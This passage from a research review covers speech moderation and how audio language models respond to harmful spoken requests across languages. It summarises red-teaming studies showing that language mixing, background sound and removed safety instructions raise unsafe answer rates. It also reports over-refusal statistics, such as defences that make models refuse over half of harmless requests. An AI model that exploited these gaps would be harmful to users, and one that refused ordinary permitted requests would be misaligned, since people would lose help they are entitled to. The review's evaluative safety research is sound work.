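Adaptation clearly improved the score only in Bhojpuri. The improvement in Malayalam was about as large as the variation between random sets, and the one in Haryanvi was smaller. In Odia, adaptation lowered the score by two to three points at every set size. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that very small sets contain too few pairs to reorganise the vectors usefully, while larger sets can cause the network to fit peculiarities of the chosen clips.

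In an earlier version of the study, the researchers reported that adaptation had beaten Gupta and colleagues' result in Punjabi. They based this claim on a single random set and withdrew it after repeating the test.

Other encoders gave similar results, except for Whisper. With 50 examples per label, Whisper's average rose from 77.1 to 79.2 percent. Its training to transcribe speech may explain the difference, but it was also trained on far more data than some of the other encoders.

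In every test except the one with written descriptions, the final classifier learned from all of ADIMA's labelled training clips. The "few" examples were used only to adapt the vectors beforehand. The paper concludes that CLAP reduces the amount of labelled data needed, but its main tests did not reduce that amount, so the study does not show that a few dozen labelled clips are enough.

Its evidence on unseen languages is also doubtful. The paper reports almost no loss on average when each language is left out of training in turn. But in seven languages, the best score is the same to one decimal place whether or not the language was in the training data. This is very unlikely for separately trained classifiers, so some figures may have come from the same run. Spiesberger and colleagues' results are better evidence that detection carries over to a new language.

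The 2024 study by Sankaran and colleagues did limit the labelled data. In its smallest test, the classifier learned from 50 clips per language, 500 in all. Using Whisper's vectors, it averaged a macro-F1 of about 80 percent across the ten languages, and training on four times as many clips barely changed the score.

Tamil was the exception. With 50 clips per language, accuracy on Tamil was 73.3 percent, barely above the 72 percent from giving every clip the same label. With 200 clips per language, it rose to 78.4 percent.

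These scores may be too high. They are higher than the scores the same researchers later obtained from unadapted Whisper vectors with all the training clips. The earlier study does not report results for repeated random samples, and the researchers chose the length of training after repeated testing.

### Threats, incitement and harmful requests

A profanity detector misses many kinds of harm. Under ADIMA's rules, neither a calm threat to burn down a neighbour's shop nor a polite request for help with a burglary is abusive if it contains no swear word or abusive phrase. MuTox includes threats and hate speech but has no category for requests for help with a crime. A high score on either dataset is therefore weak evidence that a classifier could protect a voice assistant.

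Incitement may also depend on ordinary words. In *Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages*, Jacobs, Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023) searched Kenyan radio broadcasts for 14 Swahili words that experts considered inflammatory, including those for "cockroaches", "machete" and "tribe". These words are often harmless, so their system was meant to find recordings for human moderators to review.

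The system compared stretches of sound with ten spoken examples of each word, about a minute of Swahili in total. Its encoder was trained on five other languages: Abkhazian, Czech, Basque, Swedish and Tamil. A Swahili speaker checked 100 results from the system and 100 from each of three speech recognisers.

| System | Swahili training data or examples | Results that contained a listed word (percent) |
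|---|---|---|
| Sound matching | about 1 minute | 45 |
| Recogniser | 5 minutes | 36 |
| Recogniser | 1 hour | 42 |
| Recogniser | 30 hours | 52 |

Jacobs and colleagues checked only 100 results from each system, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favoured sound matching, because they checked its 100 best matches but chose the recognisers' results at random. They did not measure how many inflammatory words each system missed.

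On clean recordings of people reading aloud, even the recogniser with five minutes of training did better overall than sound matching, in both Swahili and Wolof. Sound matching may therefore be most useful where a language has almost no transcribed speech and the recordings are noisy.

### Platform moderation in African languages

Public information about how platforms moderate spoken African languages is sparse and often second-hand. Writing for Global Voices, Chamisa (2026) recounts a March 2026 Christian Science Monitor report about Bereket Tsegay, a former TikTok moderator in Kenya. Tsegay spoke Amharic but had to review videos in many languages he did not understand. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and he took it down if many people had reported it.

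His account describes human review, not the performance of an audio classifier. TikTok told the Christian Science Monitor that it combines technology with human moderators across many languages, but declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover.

Chamisa also writes that more than 98 percent of Africa's languages are essentially invisible to moderation systems. The figure comes from a 2025 study, *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, which found that only 42 African languages were meaningfully represented in the models it reviewed. The study compared language models, so it does not show which languages platforms' moderation tools can process.

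TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second, according to its own enforcement data, which Chamisa cites from Business Daily Africa. TikTok attributes most of the removals to automated systems. These totals do not show how many videos were removed for what someone said, or how many harmful videos in Swahili or Luo stayed up.

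## How audio models respond to harmful spoken requests

An audio model asked aloud for help with a burglary can refuse, help, or misunderstand and talk about something else. Researchers have measured these responses mainly in well-resourced European languages. In an early study using synthetic voices, *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) found that spoken requests generally received harmful answers more often than typed ones. Later studies added natural voices, code-switching and some South Asian languages.

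### Natural voices in five European languages

Savoldi and colleagues built RedVox from two text datasets, one of dangerous requests and one of stereotypes. Fifty-two volunteers turned each item into two kinds of request. For the first, they read the harmful part aloud and typed a short follow-up. One volunteer, for example, said they wanted to buy an unregistered firearm and typed "Please tell me how." For the second, they typed the whole request, and the researchers paired it with six seconds of silence, ambient noise or the babble of other voices.

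The main results cover eight models and the 3,414 requests that the researchers could release. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, using Whisper transcripts of the spoken parts. It labelled each answer safe, safe by accident, controversial or unsafe, where "controversial" means the harm depends on the context. On 250 answers that people had also labelled, GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 94 percent for whether the model understood the request and 79 percent for the three levels of safety.

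Models gave unsafe answers to 5.1 percent of requests in English and 10 percent in the other four languages. The rate of controversial answers differed less, at 10.3 percent in English and 13 percent in the other four. The table gives the unsafe response rate in each language and the share of all answers that were safe by accident, as percentages with the decimals dropped.

| Model | English | German | Spanish | Italian | French | Safe by accident, all languages |
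|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 | 13 | 19 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 12 | 15 | 26 | 17 | 16 | 4 |
| Voxtral | 14 | 24 | 28 | 26 | 28 | 0 |

Much of the average gap comes from the open models. Voxtral's rate was twice as high in Spanish and French as in English, while the three commercial models' rates were at 5 percent or less in every language.

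GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe response rate, but 9.9 percent of its answers (16 percent in German) were safe only because it misunderstood the request. Even without those requests, its overall unsafe response rate would be only 1 or 2 percent, so misunderstanding does not explain the low rate. The misunderstandings matter more for usefulness, since a model that misunderstands harmful requests probably misunderstands ordinary ones too.

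Across all eight models, accidentally safe answers were no more common in the other languages than in English. The models therefore understood all five languages about equally well, and the measured gap is unlikely to understate the real one, as it can in Yoruba or Somali.

Two features of the dataset make the gap hard to interpret. The English set started with all 531 items and the other sets with half of them, so many English requests have no counterpart in the other languages. Also, only about a quarter of the requests in the released set are spoken. In the rest, the harmful content is typed and the audio is irrelevant, so the difference between 5.1 and 10 percent reflects how models respond to typed requests accompanied by sound more than how they respond to speech.

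Requests involving stereotypes produced the most controversial answers. Answers endorsed the claim that Germans are hard-working and punctual, for example, and gave anecdotes supporting the claim that men can't do the dishes. A safeguard designed to detect dangerous instructions would probably miss both kinds of answer.

#### Recordings that volunteers withheld

Half of the volunteers withheld their recordings. In the questionnaire, participants' average comfort with releasing harmful content as text was at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they were far less comfortable releasing it in their own voices. When asked what would help, 48.7 percent wanted technology that disguises their voices and 28.2 percent wanted strong privacy guarantees. Some also had trouble finding a private place to say the requests aloud.

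Because of the missing recordings, the released set has only three voices each in Spanish and French. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the full and released sets, but three speakers cannot represent the range of accents in either language.

### Typed requests, background sound and speech

To separate the effect of sound from that of language, Savoldi and colleagues also gave the models the typed requests without audio. They compared the combined share of unsafe and controversial answers for text alone, text with background sound, and speech.

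For most of the open models, the share was lowest with text alone, higher with text and background sound, and highest with speech. Adding sound to the same typed request raised Voxtral's share by up to 20 percentage points. The added sound was silence or noise, which does not change what the user is asking, so poor speech recognition cannot explain this increase. Safety training on text may not fully carry over to requests that include any audio. Qwen3-Omni was an exception, since only one type of background sound raised its share.

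Speech had the highest shares overall, from 10 to 44 percent depending on the model. But the comparison between speech and text is harder to interpret than the one between text with and without sound, because the wording also changed. The typed version makes the request in a single message, while the spoken version splits it between a recording and a typed follow-up. A model might respond differently to a split request even if both parts were typed.

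RedVox has no speech-only requests, although people normally use voice assistants this way. Savoldi and colleagues left them out because earlier work had found that models understand speech-only instructions less well, which could have led to more unrelated answers.

### Accents in synthetic and natural voices

Roh and colleagues found a large effect of accent in English, but it depended on how they synthesised the voices. Some voices were trained on accented English from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore. Others were built for another language, such as Korean, Arabic or Tamil, and read English text.

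Across five models, the average unsafe response rate was 2.02 percent with a standard American voice, 2.54 percent with voices trained on accented English, and 11.42 percent with voices built for other languages. The voices closest to real accented English therefore raised the rate only slightly. The voices built for other languages may have raised it more because they mispronounced English in ways that few people do, or because their accents were harder for the models.

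RedVox allows a test with real people, because 13 of its 18 English speakers were not native speakers. Savoldi and colleagues ranked the outcomes from safe to unsafe, with accidentally safe answers just below fully safe ones. They then measured the effect with a correlation r:

$$r = P(\text{non-native speaker gets the worse outcome}) - P(\text{native speaker gets the worse outcome})$$

Each probability refers to a randomly chosen pair of answers, one to a speaker from each group. A value of 0 means neither group does worse.

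The difference between native and non-native speakers was negligible or not statistically significant in five of the eight models. Gemma 4 and Voxtral showed small effects. GPT-realtime-2 showed the largest effect, at 0.346, mainly because it gave non-native speakers more accidentally safe answers. It was therefore more likely to misunderstand non-native speakers, which is a different problem from giving them more harmful answers.

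These results make it risky to use synthetic accents to estimate the danger to real speakers. But accents that RedVox lacks could still have an effect. Its non-native speakers were proficient researchers at European institutions, and it compared them with only five native speakers. A Pashto speaker with basic English might have a very different experience.

### Two languages in one request

*SpeechJBB* tests audio models with entirely spoken requests. It translated 100 harmful English prompts into German, Spanish, French and Italian, then used GPT-4o to mix the languages in pairs, with about 40 to 60 percent of the words from each. A person fluent in all five languages checked the prompts and recordings. All the speech came from one synthetic voice, so the results do not reflect differences between speakers.

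The table gives the unsafe response rates (%) of nine models for requests in one language, in English mixed with another language, and in two languages other than English. The last two columns show the percentage of harmless requests that each model carried out.

| Model | Harmful: one language | Harmful: mix with English | Harmful: mix without English | Harmless: one language | Harmless: mix without English |
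|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6 | 3.8 | 14.2 | 56.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 79.6 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 7.8 | 16.8 | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8 | 10.8 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 65.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 47.8 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 86.4 | 61.7 |
| SALMONN | 24.8 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 27.6 | 12.7 |
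| Voxtral | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 96.0 | 68.5 |
| Average | 16.4 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 70.9 | 55.7 |

Mixing English with another language raised the average rate by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Mixtures without English had a higher average rate, and the increase was clear in six of the nine models. For Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral, the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and SALMONN's rate fell.

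Some of the increase may come from leaving out English rather than from mixing languages. The single-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest rate. If the English rate was half the rate in each of the other four languages, those four would average 18.2 percent, and mixing two of them would add 2.7 points, not 4.5. Comparing each mixture with the same two languages on their own would settle this.

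Some models also had much higher rates of unsafe answers in *SpeechJBB* than in RedVox. Voxtral, for example, answered unsafely to 46.8 percent of the single-language requests in *SpeechJBB*, compared with 21 percent of all requests in RedVox. *SpeechJBB* has no "controversial" label and counts an answer as unsafe if it is on topic, useful for the harmful purpose and not an explicit refusal. It also instructed the models to answer directly with no introduction, which might have discouraged warnings and refusals. The absolute rates are therefore less informative than the differences between conditions.

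### Whether misunderstanding explains the unsafe answers

*SpeechJBB* concludes that the unsafe answers reflect a failure of safety training, not of comprehension, because they became more common in mixed speech even though the models understood less of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best evidence. It carried out nearly as many harmless requests in mixtures without English as in single languages, so its understanding had hardly changed, but its unsafe response rate almost tripled. GPT-4o's rate more than doubled, while its success on harmless requests fell by only about eight points.

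On average, models refused 81.5 percent of harmful requests in single languages and 69.8 percent in language mixtures without English. Deflections rose from 2 to 9.3 percent, and unsafe answers rose by 4.5 points. The rise in deflections therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the drop in refusals, which suggests that misunderstanding had the larger effect on how models responded.

A model can also misunderstand only part of a request. It might recognise that the speaker wants instructions and what object they involve, but miss the word that makes the purpose criminal. It could then give a useful answer without recognising a reason to refuse. The harmless requests in *SpeechJBB* cannot rule this out, because they measure only whether a model understands the general task.

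#### SALMONN

SALMONN's unsafe response rate fell from 24.8 percent for requests in a single language to 10.7 percent for requests in a mix of languages without English. The share of harmless requests that it carried out also fell, from 27.6 to 12.7 percent. In both conditions, it carried out harmful requests almost as often as harmless ones. It seems to have become less able to carry out requests of any kind.

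SALMONN also refused 61.8 percent of harmless requests in single languages, only about ten percentage points below its refusal rate for harmful ones. Its refusals are therefore little evidence that it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *SpeechJBB* counts an empty answer as a refusal, which may have inflated the 61.8 percent figure. On spoken mathematics questions, SALMONN gave no answer 35.4 percent of the time and a correct answer 2.2 percent of the time.

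Gemma 3n has one of the lowest unsafe response rates in *SpeechJBB*, but empty answers may make it look safer than it is. It gave no answer to 91 percent of the mathematics questions. It also refused 39.4 percent of harmless requests made in a single language.

SALMONN fits the pattern in which poor comprehension makes a model look safer. The average unsafe response rate of the other eight models rises from 15.3 to 22.2 percent, a larger increase than the published one. The results for the two groups of models suggest that mixing languages weakens both understanding and refusals, and that whether unsafe responses rise or fall depends on which weakens more.

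#### Errors by the judge

Another possible explanation is that the judge, GPT-4.1, misclassified deflections as harmful answers. Two people labelled a sample of 180 answers, 60 for each of the judge's three labels. For answers the judge had labelled "jailbroken", meaning harmful, 80.8 percent of the human labels agreed. The human labels were also "jailbroken" 13.3 percent of the time for answers the judge had labelled as deflections, and 1.7 percent of the time for those it had labelled as refusals.

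These shares allow a rough correction. If the judge made the same errors in every condition, the rates for single languages and for mixtures without English would be:

$$0.808 \times 16.4 + 0.133 \times 2.0 + 0.017 \times 81.5 \approx 14.9\%$$

$$0.808 \times 20.9 + 0.133 \times 9.3 + 0.017 \times 69.8 \approx 19.3\%$$

The difference remains about 4.4 points. However, the judge agreed with people less often on mixtures without English (76.7 percent) than on single languages (87.8 percent). *SpeechJBB* does not report how many of the extra disagreements involved harmful answers. If most of them did, the true increase could be much smaller.

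### Harmful tool requests in six Indian languages

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested spoken requests in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. The harmful requests cover 11 types of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and ask an assistant to use tools (software functions for tasks such as sending messages). Language models adapted these requests to Indian settings and translated them, and synthesisers turned the text into speech.

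The study compared three direct audio models with three cascades that all used Whisper large-v3. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each system refused.

| System | Design | English | Six Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| KimiAudio 7B | Direct | 51.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Direct | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 7B | Direct | 7.5 | 15.3 |
| Whisper and Qwen3 8B | Cascade | 56.0 | 46.5 |
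| Whisper and Gemma 3 27B | Cascade | 59.6 | 38.2 |
| Whisper and Llama 3.3 70B | Cascade | 39.0 | 47.1 |

KimiAudio refused almost none of the harmful requests in the Indian languages. The cascades still refused at least 38 percent, even though Whisper transcribes several of these languages poorly.

Jain and colleagues do not report how often the systems carried out the harmful tasks, but they did test ordinary tool requests. KimiAudio supplied the right details for 57.6 percent of English requests and 28.2 percent of requests in the Indian languages. It could therefore still complete some tasks in those languages, so the drop in its refusals is a real concern. Qwen2.5-Omni supplied the right details for only 1.7 percent of requests in English and 0.3 percent in the Indian languages, so it would rarely have completed a harmful task in the required format, regardless of how often it refused.

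The two groups differ in model size as well as system design. All three direct models have 7 billion parameters, while two of the cascades use much larger language models. Unlike Billa's comparison, this one does not use matched language models, so the cascades' better results could come from their language models' safety training rather than from having a transcript.

The cascades also depended on an instruction to refuse harmful requests. In a smaller test in English and Hindi, Jain and colleagues removed it, and the refusal rates of the Gemma and Llama cascades fell to about a quarter of their previous level. A developer who builds on one of these models without such an instruction could get far fewer refusals than the table shows.

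The two language columns do not cover the same requests. The English set includes both the original requests from an existing benchmark and versions adapted to India, while the other sets include only translations of the adapted versions. This could explain why Audio Flamingo 3 and the Llama cascade refused more often in the Indian languages. An average across six languages can also hide large differences between them, since Hindi, for example, has far more digital text than Malayalam.

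Transcription errors lowered performance on ordinary tasks. When Jain and colleagues gave the cascades correct transcripts in place of Whisper's, the share of correct details rose by at least 24 percent on average in the languages other than Hindi. They did not repeat this test with the harmful requests, so it is unclear whether better transcripts would lead to more refusals, more harmful actions or both.

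### Cultural harms in ten languages

A model can also cause offence by accepting a prejudiced question or misjudging a local custom. *ACID Test* (Dutta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studks this in Arabic, Bengali, English, French, Gujarati, Hindi, Russian, Telugu, Turkish and Vietnamese. Its dataset, ACID, has 1,315 hours of synthetic speech. The single-question test uses 1,162 prompts, each in all ten languages, on subjects such as religion, migration and corruption.

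Dutta and colleagues tested ten open models on the dataset and two commercial ones on a sample. They used Llama Guard to label the answers safe or unsafe. Most models had an unsafe response rate close to zero, but the researchers attribute this to irrelevant answers. LTU, for example, often described the recording with phrases such as "person speaking". When the researchers asked about dowry deaths in Bengali culture, Qwen-Audio answered only "Speech".

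LTU-AS and SALMONN gave unsafe answers more often. They tended to repeat the question instead of answering it, and Llama Guard can flag even the transcript of an offensive question. MERaLiON, a model developed for Singapore, engaged more with the questions. When one question called a group of neighbours "degenerate", MERaLiON offered a definition without challenging the premise.

Dutta and colleagues do not publish unsafe response rates by language, so ACID cannot show whether models were less safe in Telugu or Gujarati than in English. Llama Guard might also have missed harmful answers in some languages, just as it missed harmful prompts in AfriGuard's African languages.

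To check relevance, the researchers measured how similar each answer was to the question. On the single questions, MERaLiON scored 0.43 in Gujarati and 0.32 in English. It is unlikely to understand Gujarati better than English, so the score is a poor measure of comprehension across languages. A model can also score well by repeating the question, and the researchers had to lower the scores of models that did this.

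ACID's recordings may have been hard to follow. Whisper's word error rate averaged 45.4 percent on the single questions, compared with 2.4 to 7.2 percent for the single-language recordings in *SpeechJBB*, which used a different recogniser. Whisper is weak in some of ACID's languages, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the synthetic speech. Either way, ACID provides stronger evidence that older audio models fail to understand questions than that they handle cultural subjects safely.

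### What developers disclose about speech safety

Few developers publish comparable tests of their own. Savoldi and colleagues searched the technical reports and model cards of 38 speech models for terms such as "safety", "toxicity" and "jailbreak". They found that 11 developers had documented safety tests and named the languages tested. Three more had addressed safety without naming any languages. Developers may run tests they do not publish, so the survey measures only disclosure.

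Only three of the 38 releases, or 8 percent, document tests beyond English:

| Model | Languages in the safety tests |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | English, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Japanese, Chinese |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | English, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese |
| Raon Speech | English, Korean |

According to the survey, Microsoft tested Phi-4-Multimodal with spoken requests in all eight languages but did not release the data, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests. Despite the model's safety training and unusually broad testing, up to 44 percent of its answers in RedVox were unsafe or controversial.

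SeaLLMs-Audio was built for Southeast Asia, and the survey lists safety tests with typed and spoken input. The tests cover three of the region's main languages, but not others such as Javanese, Burmese or Khmer.

A general safety test may also leave out speech. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3, the survey lists tests with text and images but none with spoken input. Kimi-Audio's developers did test spoken requests, but only in English. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that an English-only test can miss a lot, since Kimi-Audio refused about half of the harmful requests in English but almost none in the Indian languages.

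### African languages

There appear to be no published tests of harmful spoken requests in African languages. A search of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 returned only studies whose summaries or excerpts did not mention speech. The search may have missed work that uses different terms or appears elsewhere, but RedVox also reports no such tests in its review of earlier testing or its survey of developers.

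A spoken test would need to allow for the comprehension problems that researchers have already found in African languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts in these languages, had three native speakers label answers to 50 prompts for each model and language. Models gave harmful answers less often in Igbo and Amharic than in Swahili, but *TukaBench* warns that this could be mistaken for greater safety. It therefore considers deflections alongside harmful answers, and *SpeechJBB* adopted its deflection label.

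RedVox gives its judge Whisper transcripts, which works in five languages that Whisper handles well, but Whisper makes far too many errors in unscripted Amharic for this to work. Researchers could instead give the judge the text that the speakers read aloud, and ask Amharic speakers to check the labels.

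## Guardrails and safety methods built for audio models

Developers can protect a voice assistant by filtering a transcript, classifying the recording itself or changing the activations of the model that answers. AudioGuard, OmniGuard, SARSteer and SALMONN-Guard cover these options. None of their papers reports results for spoken requests in a low-resource language, so how well they would work in Pashto has to be inferred from their designs and from tests in other languages.

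### AudioGuard

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) divides the work between two classifiers that run at the same time. One, SoundGuard, scores the recording from 0 to 1 for each of many cues, such as a child's voice, gunfire, a scream or the voice of one of more than 6,000 public figures. It consists of an existing encoder trained to tell speakers apart and a small neural network.

On the other path, Whisper large-v3 transcribes the recording. TextGuard, a version of the small language model Gemma 3 with extra training, then scores the transcript for 15 types of harm, such as fraud and harassment.

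Rules combine the two sets of scores. If s are the sound scores, c the content scores and τ the thresholds, a rule r applies when:

$$s_k \geq \tau_k \text{ for every sound cue } k \text{ in } r \quad \text{and} \quad c_\ell \geq \tau_\ell \text{ for every type of harm } \ell \text{ in } r$$

Suppose a rule blocks misinformation in a public figure's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. An English clip scores 0.9 for the voice and 0.8 for misinformation, so the system blocks it. In Pashto, a faulty transcript might lower the second score to 0.2, and the clip would pass even though SoundGuard recognised the voice. A burglary request in an ordinary voice contains no sound cue, so AudioGuard handles it like any other recogniser followed by a text filter, and errors combine as in the earlier two-stage calculation.

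Developers can change the rules without retraining either classifier, but accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. On the main speech test, it was 83.2 percent with all thresholds at 0.5, 21.5 percent at 0.1 and 33.2 percent at 0.9. Developers may therefore have to reset the thresholds for each language.

To prepare TextGuard for transcription errors, Kang and colleagues converted text into speech and transcribed it with a recogniser. This raised TextGuard's accuracy on the speech test from 90.2 to 93.6 percent, whereas An and colleagues' filter became less accurate after training on faulty transcripts. Neither result shows what would happen at the much higher transcription error rates for Acholi or Tigrinya.

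AudioGuard scored 83.2 percent and Gemini 3 scored 35.7 percent on a measure that requires labelling both the speaker and the content correctly. On content alone, TextGuard scored 93.6 percent and Gemini 3 scored 93.4 percent, so nearly all of the advantage comes from identifying voices. Some of the sound results are inconsistent. On one set of recordings, AudioGuard's combined accuracy is 89 percent and SoundGuard's accuracy is 79 percent, even though combined accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on either label alone.

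#### Training in English, testing in 17 languages

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, which defines harm using the policies of more than 20 audio platforms. They used Google Translate to translate 1,350 English examples into each of 16 other languages, then synthesised the speech. They kept only examples on which three annotators agreed, but they describe no separate check of the translations by native speakers.

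TextGuard's safety training used only English. The table compares its F1 with that of the original Gemma model, in percent.

| Language | Original Gemma | TextGuard | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.7 | 86.2 | 20.5 |
| French | 54.7 | 69.2 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 52.3 | 68.9 | 16.6 |
| German | 53.8 | 67.8 | 14.0 |
| Italian | 51.2 | 65.3 | 14.1 |
| Portuguese | 50.5 | 64.1 | 13.6 |
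| Polish | 49.3 | 62.7 | 13.4 |
| Chinese | 46.2 | 62.1 | 15.9 |
| Dutch | 46.6 | 61.8 | 15.2 |
| Turkish | 47.1 | 61.2 | 14.1 |
| Russian | 45.8 | 60.3 | 14.5 |
| Czech | 44.7 | 59.5 | 14.8 |
| Hungarian | 43.9 | 58.9 | 15.0 |
| Korean | 43.6 | 58.7 | 15.1 |
| Arabic | 43.1 | 58.4 | 15.3 |
| Japanese | 42.8 | 57.3 | 14.5 |
| Hindi | 41.5 | 56.2 | 14.7 |

Training in English helped in all 16 other languages, as Kang and colleagues claim. But it helped English most, so the gap between English and each of the other languages widened. The average gap grew from 18.4 to 24.2 points, and the gap for Hindi grew from 24.2 to 30 points.

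The scores outside English are also low. Half of the English content examples are harmful. If the same is true of the translated ones, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67 percent, more than TextGuard achieved in 13 of the 16 languages.

Kang and colleagues conclude that good training data in one language can reduce the need for labelling in others. But they did not train a filter on any of the other languages, so their results do not show how much accuracy is lost by relying on English. CREST's developers made such comparisons for text. All 17 languages have plenty of digital text, and none of AfriGuard's ten African languages is among them.

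### Why speech can weaken refusals

Better transcripts help a filter, but a direct audio model might still answer a spoken request that it would refuse in writing. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and spoken requests in English. The text model Qwen2 gave unsafe answers to 10 percent of the typed requests in the Figstep set. Qwen2-Audio, which contains a Qwen2 language model, gave unsafe answers to 51.6 percent of the spoken versions. Sound may not account for the whole difference, because Qwen2-Audio's additional training may have weakened its refusals in general.

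Typed words enter the language model directly, while a recording first passes through a 32-layer audio encoder and a projector. Lin and colleagues suggest that this processing gives speech a different pattern of activations from text. A model that learned to refuse certain patterns produced by text might fail to refuse the same request in speech.

They tried to restore refusals by steering, which means adding a vector v to the model's activations h while it answers:

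$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

α sets the strength of the change. They calculated v from spoken requests in two ways. In the first, they subtracted the average activation for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones. In the second, they subtracted the average for harmful requests that the model answered from the average for those it refused. The table gives the unsafe response rates on the spoken Figstep requests, in percent, along with those for SARSteer, which Lin and colleagues developed later.

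| Method | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.6 | 15.6 |
| Harmless minus harmful speech | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| Refused minus answered speech | 90.8 | 30.7 |
| SARSteer | 10.8 | 10.0 |

Both vectors calculated from speech made the models less safe. Lin and colleagues attribute this to harmful and harmless speech being so far apart inside the model that there is no reliable path from one to the other. As evidence, they report that the activations for harmful and harmless requests had a similarity of 0.67 when the requests were typed, but only 0.06 when they were spoken.

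That explanation is doubtful because their similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how requests are arranged within each group, not how far apart the two groups are. The low score therefore shows only that matching requests are arranged differently in speech.

The first vector moves a harmful request towards harmless ones, so it may also have failed simply because the request now looks harmless to the model. In their text study, Aziz and colleagues did the opposite and increased refusals by strengthening the harm signal. The vector's direction can't explain why the refusal vector also failed, so something about speech may still matter. Reversing the first vector would help to separate the two explanations.

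### SARSteer: taking the refusal signal from text

SARSteer leaves the recording unchanged and obtains its vector from a typed sentence. Lin and colleagues gave the model 100 harmful spoken requests, once as they were and once with "I cannot assist with that" added to the typed instruction. The refusal vector is the difference between the average activations:

$$\hat{v} = \mu_{\text{with refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{without it}}$$

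Adding this vector to every request could also make the model refuse harmless ones. To limit that, the researchers collected activations from 100 harmless spoken requests and used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which they varied most. They then removed the part of the refusal vector that lay along those directions. If the columns of U are the ten directions, the remaining vector is:

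$$\hat{v}_{\perp} = \hat{v} - UU^{\top}\hat{v}$$

For example, suppose the refusal vector is (3, 4) and harmless requests vary mainly in the first number. Removing the first number's contribution leaves (0, 4). With α at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the model's activations change by (0, 0.4), so their first number stays the same.

The success of a vector taken from text suggests that Qwen2-Audio's language model can still refuse, but that spoken requests often do not trigger a refusal. This resembles the finding for Sarvam-30B in Indian languages. The vector's success is weaker evidence that the model detects harm in speech, because the vector comes from an explicit refusal sentence and could push the model towards refusing any request, harmful or not.

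#### Over-refusal

Lin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as asking how to obtain an official bank statement instead of a fake one. They combine the refusal rates for both groups in a balanced refusal rate:

$$\text{BRR} = \frac{1 + \text{harmful requests refused} - \text{harmless requests refused}}{2}$$

SARSteer raised Qwen2-Audio's balanced rate from 70.2 to about 80 percent, but this rate can rise even when the model refuses more harmless requests. Without a defence, the model refused 62 percent of harmful requests and 21.6 percent of harmless ones. If it refused 90 percent of harmful requests and 30 percent of harmless ones, its balanced rate would be 80 percent.

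The table compares SARSteer with AdaShield, a typed safety instruction, on three newer models. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | No defence | AdaShield | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 54.4 | 31.2 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2 / 1.0 | 3.6 / 55.2 | 5.2 / 1.6 |
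| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 54.0 | 30.0 / 0.8 |

SARSteer caused almost no extra refusals of harmless requests in these models, but it prevented far fewer unsafe answers than it did in Qwen2-Audio. AdaShield prevented more unsafe answers but caused the models to refuse over half of the harmless requests.

Lin and colleagues counted refusals by searching answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "avoid", so the counts are approximate. An ordinary answer about which foods to avoid would count as a refusal. The phrases are in English, so a test in Pashto would need another way to count refusals.

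Lin and colleagues used synthetic speech and did not report results by language. In Ivanova's text study, strengthening the English harm signal only partly restored refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. A vector derived from an English sentence might also work only partly on speech in a low-resource language.

### OmniGuard: finding representations that agree

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's activations to detect harmful requests, without changing those activations. The method searches for a layer where sentences with the same meaning have similar activations across languages. A classifier trained to detect harm at that layer should then work in languages without training examples.

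Verma and colleagues compare N English sentences with their translations. If e is the activation for an English sentence and l the activation for a sentence in the other language, the score for a layer is:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(e_i,l_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,l_j)$$

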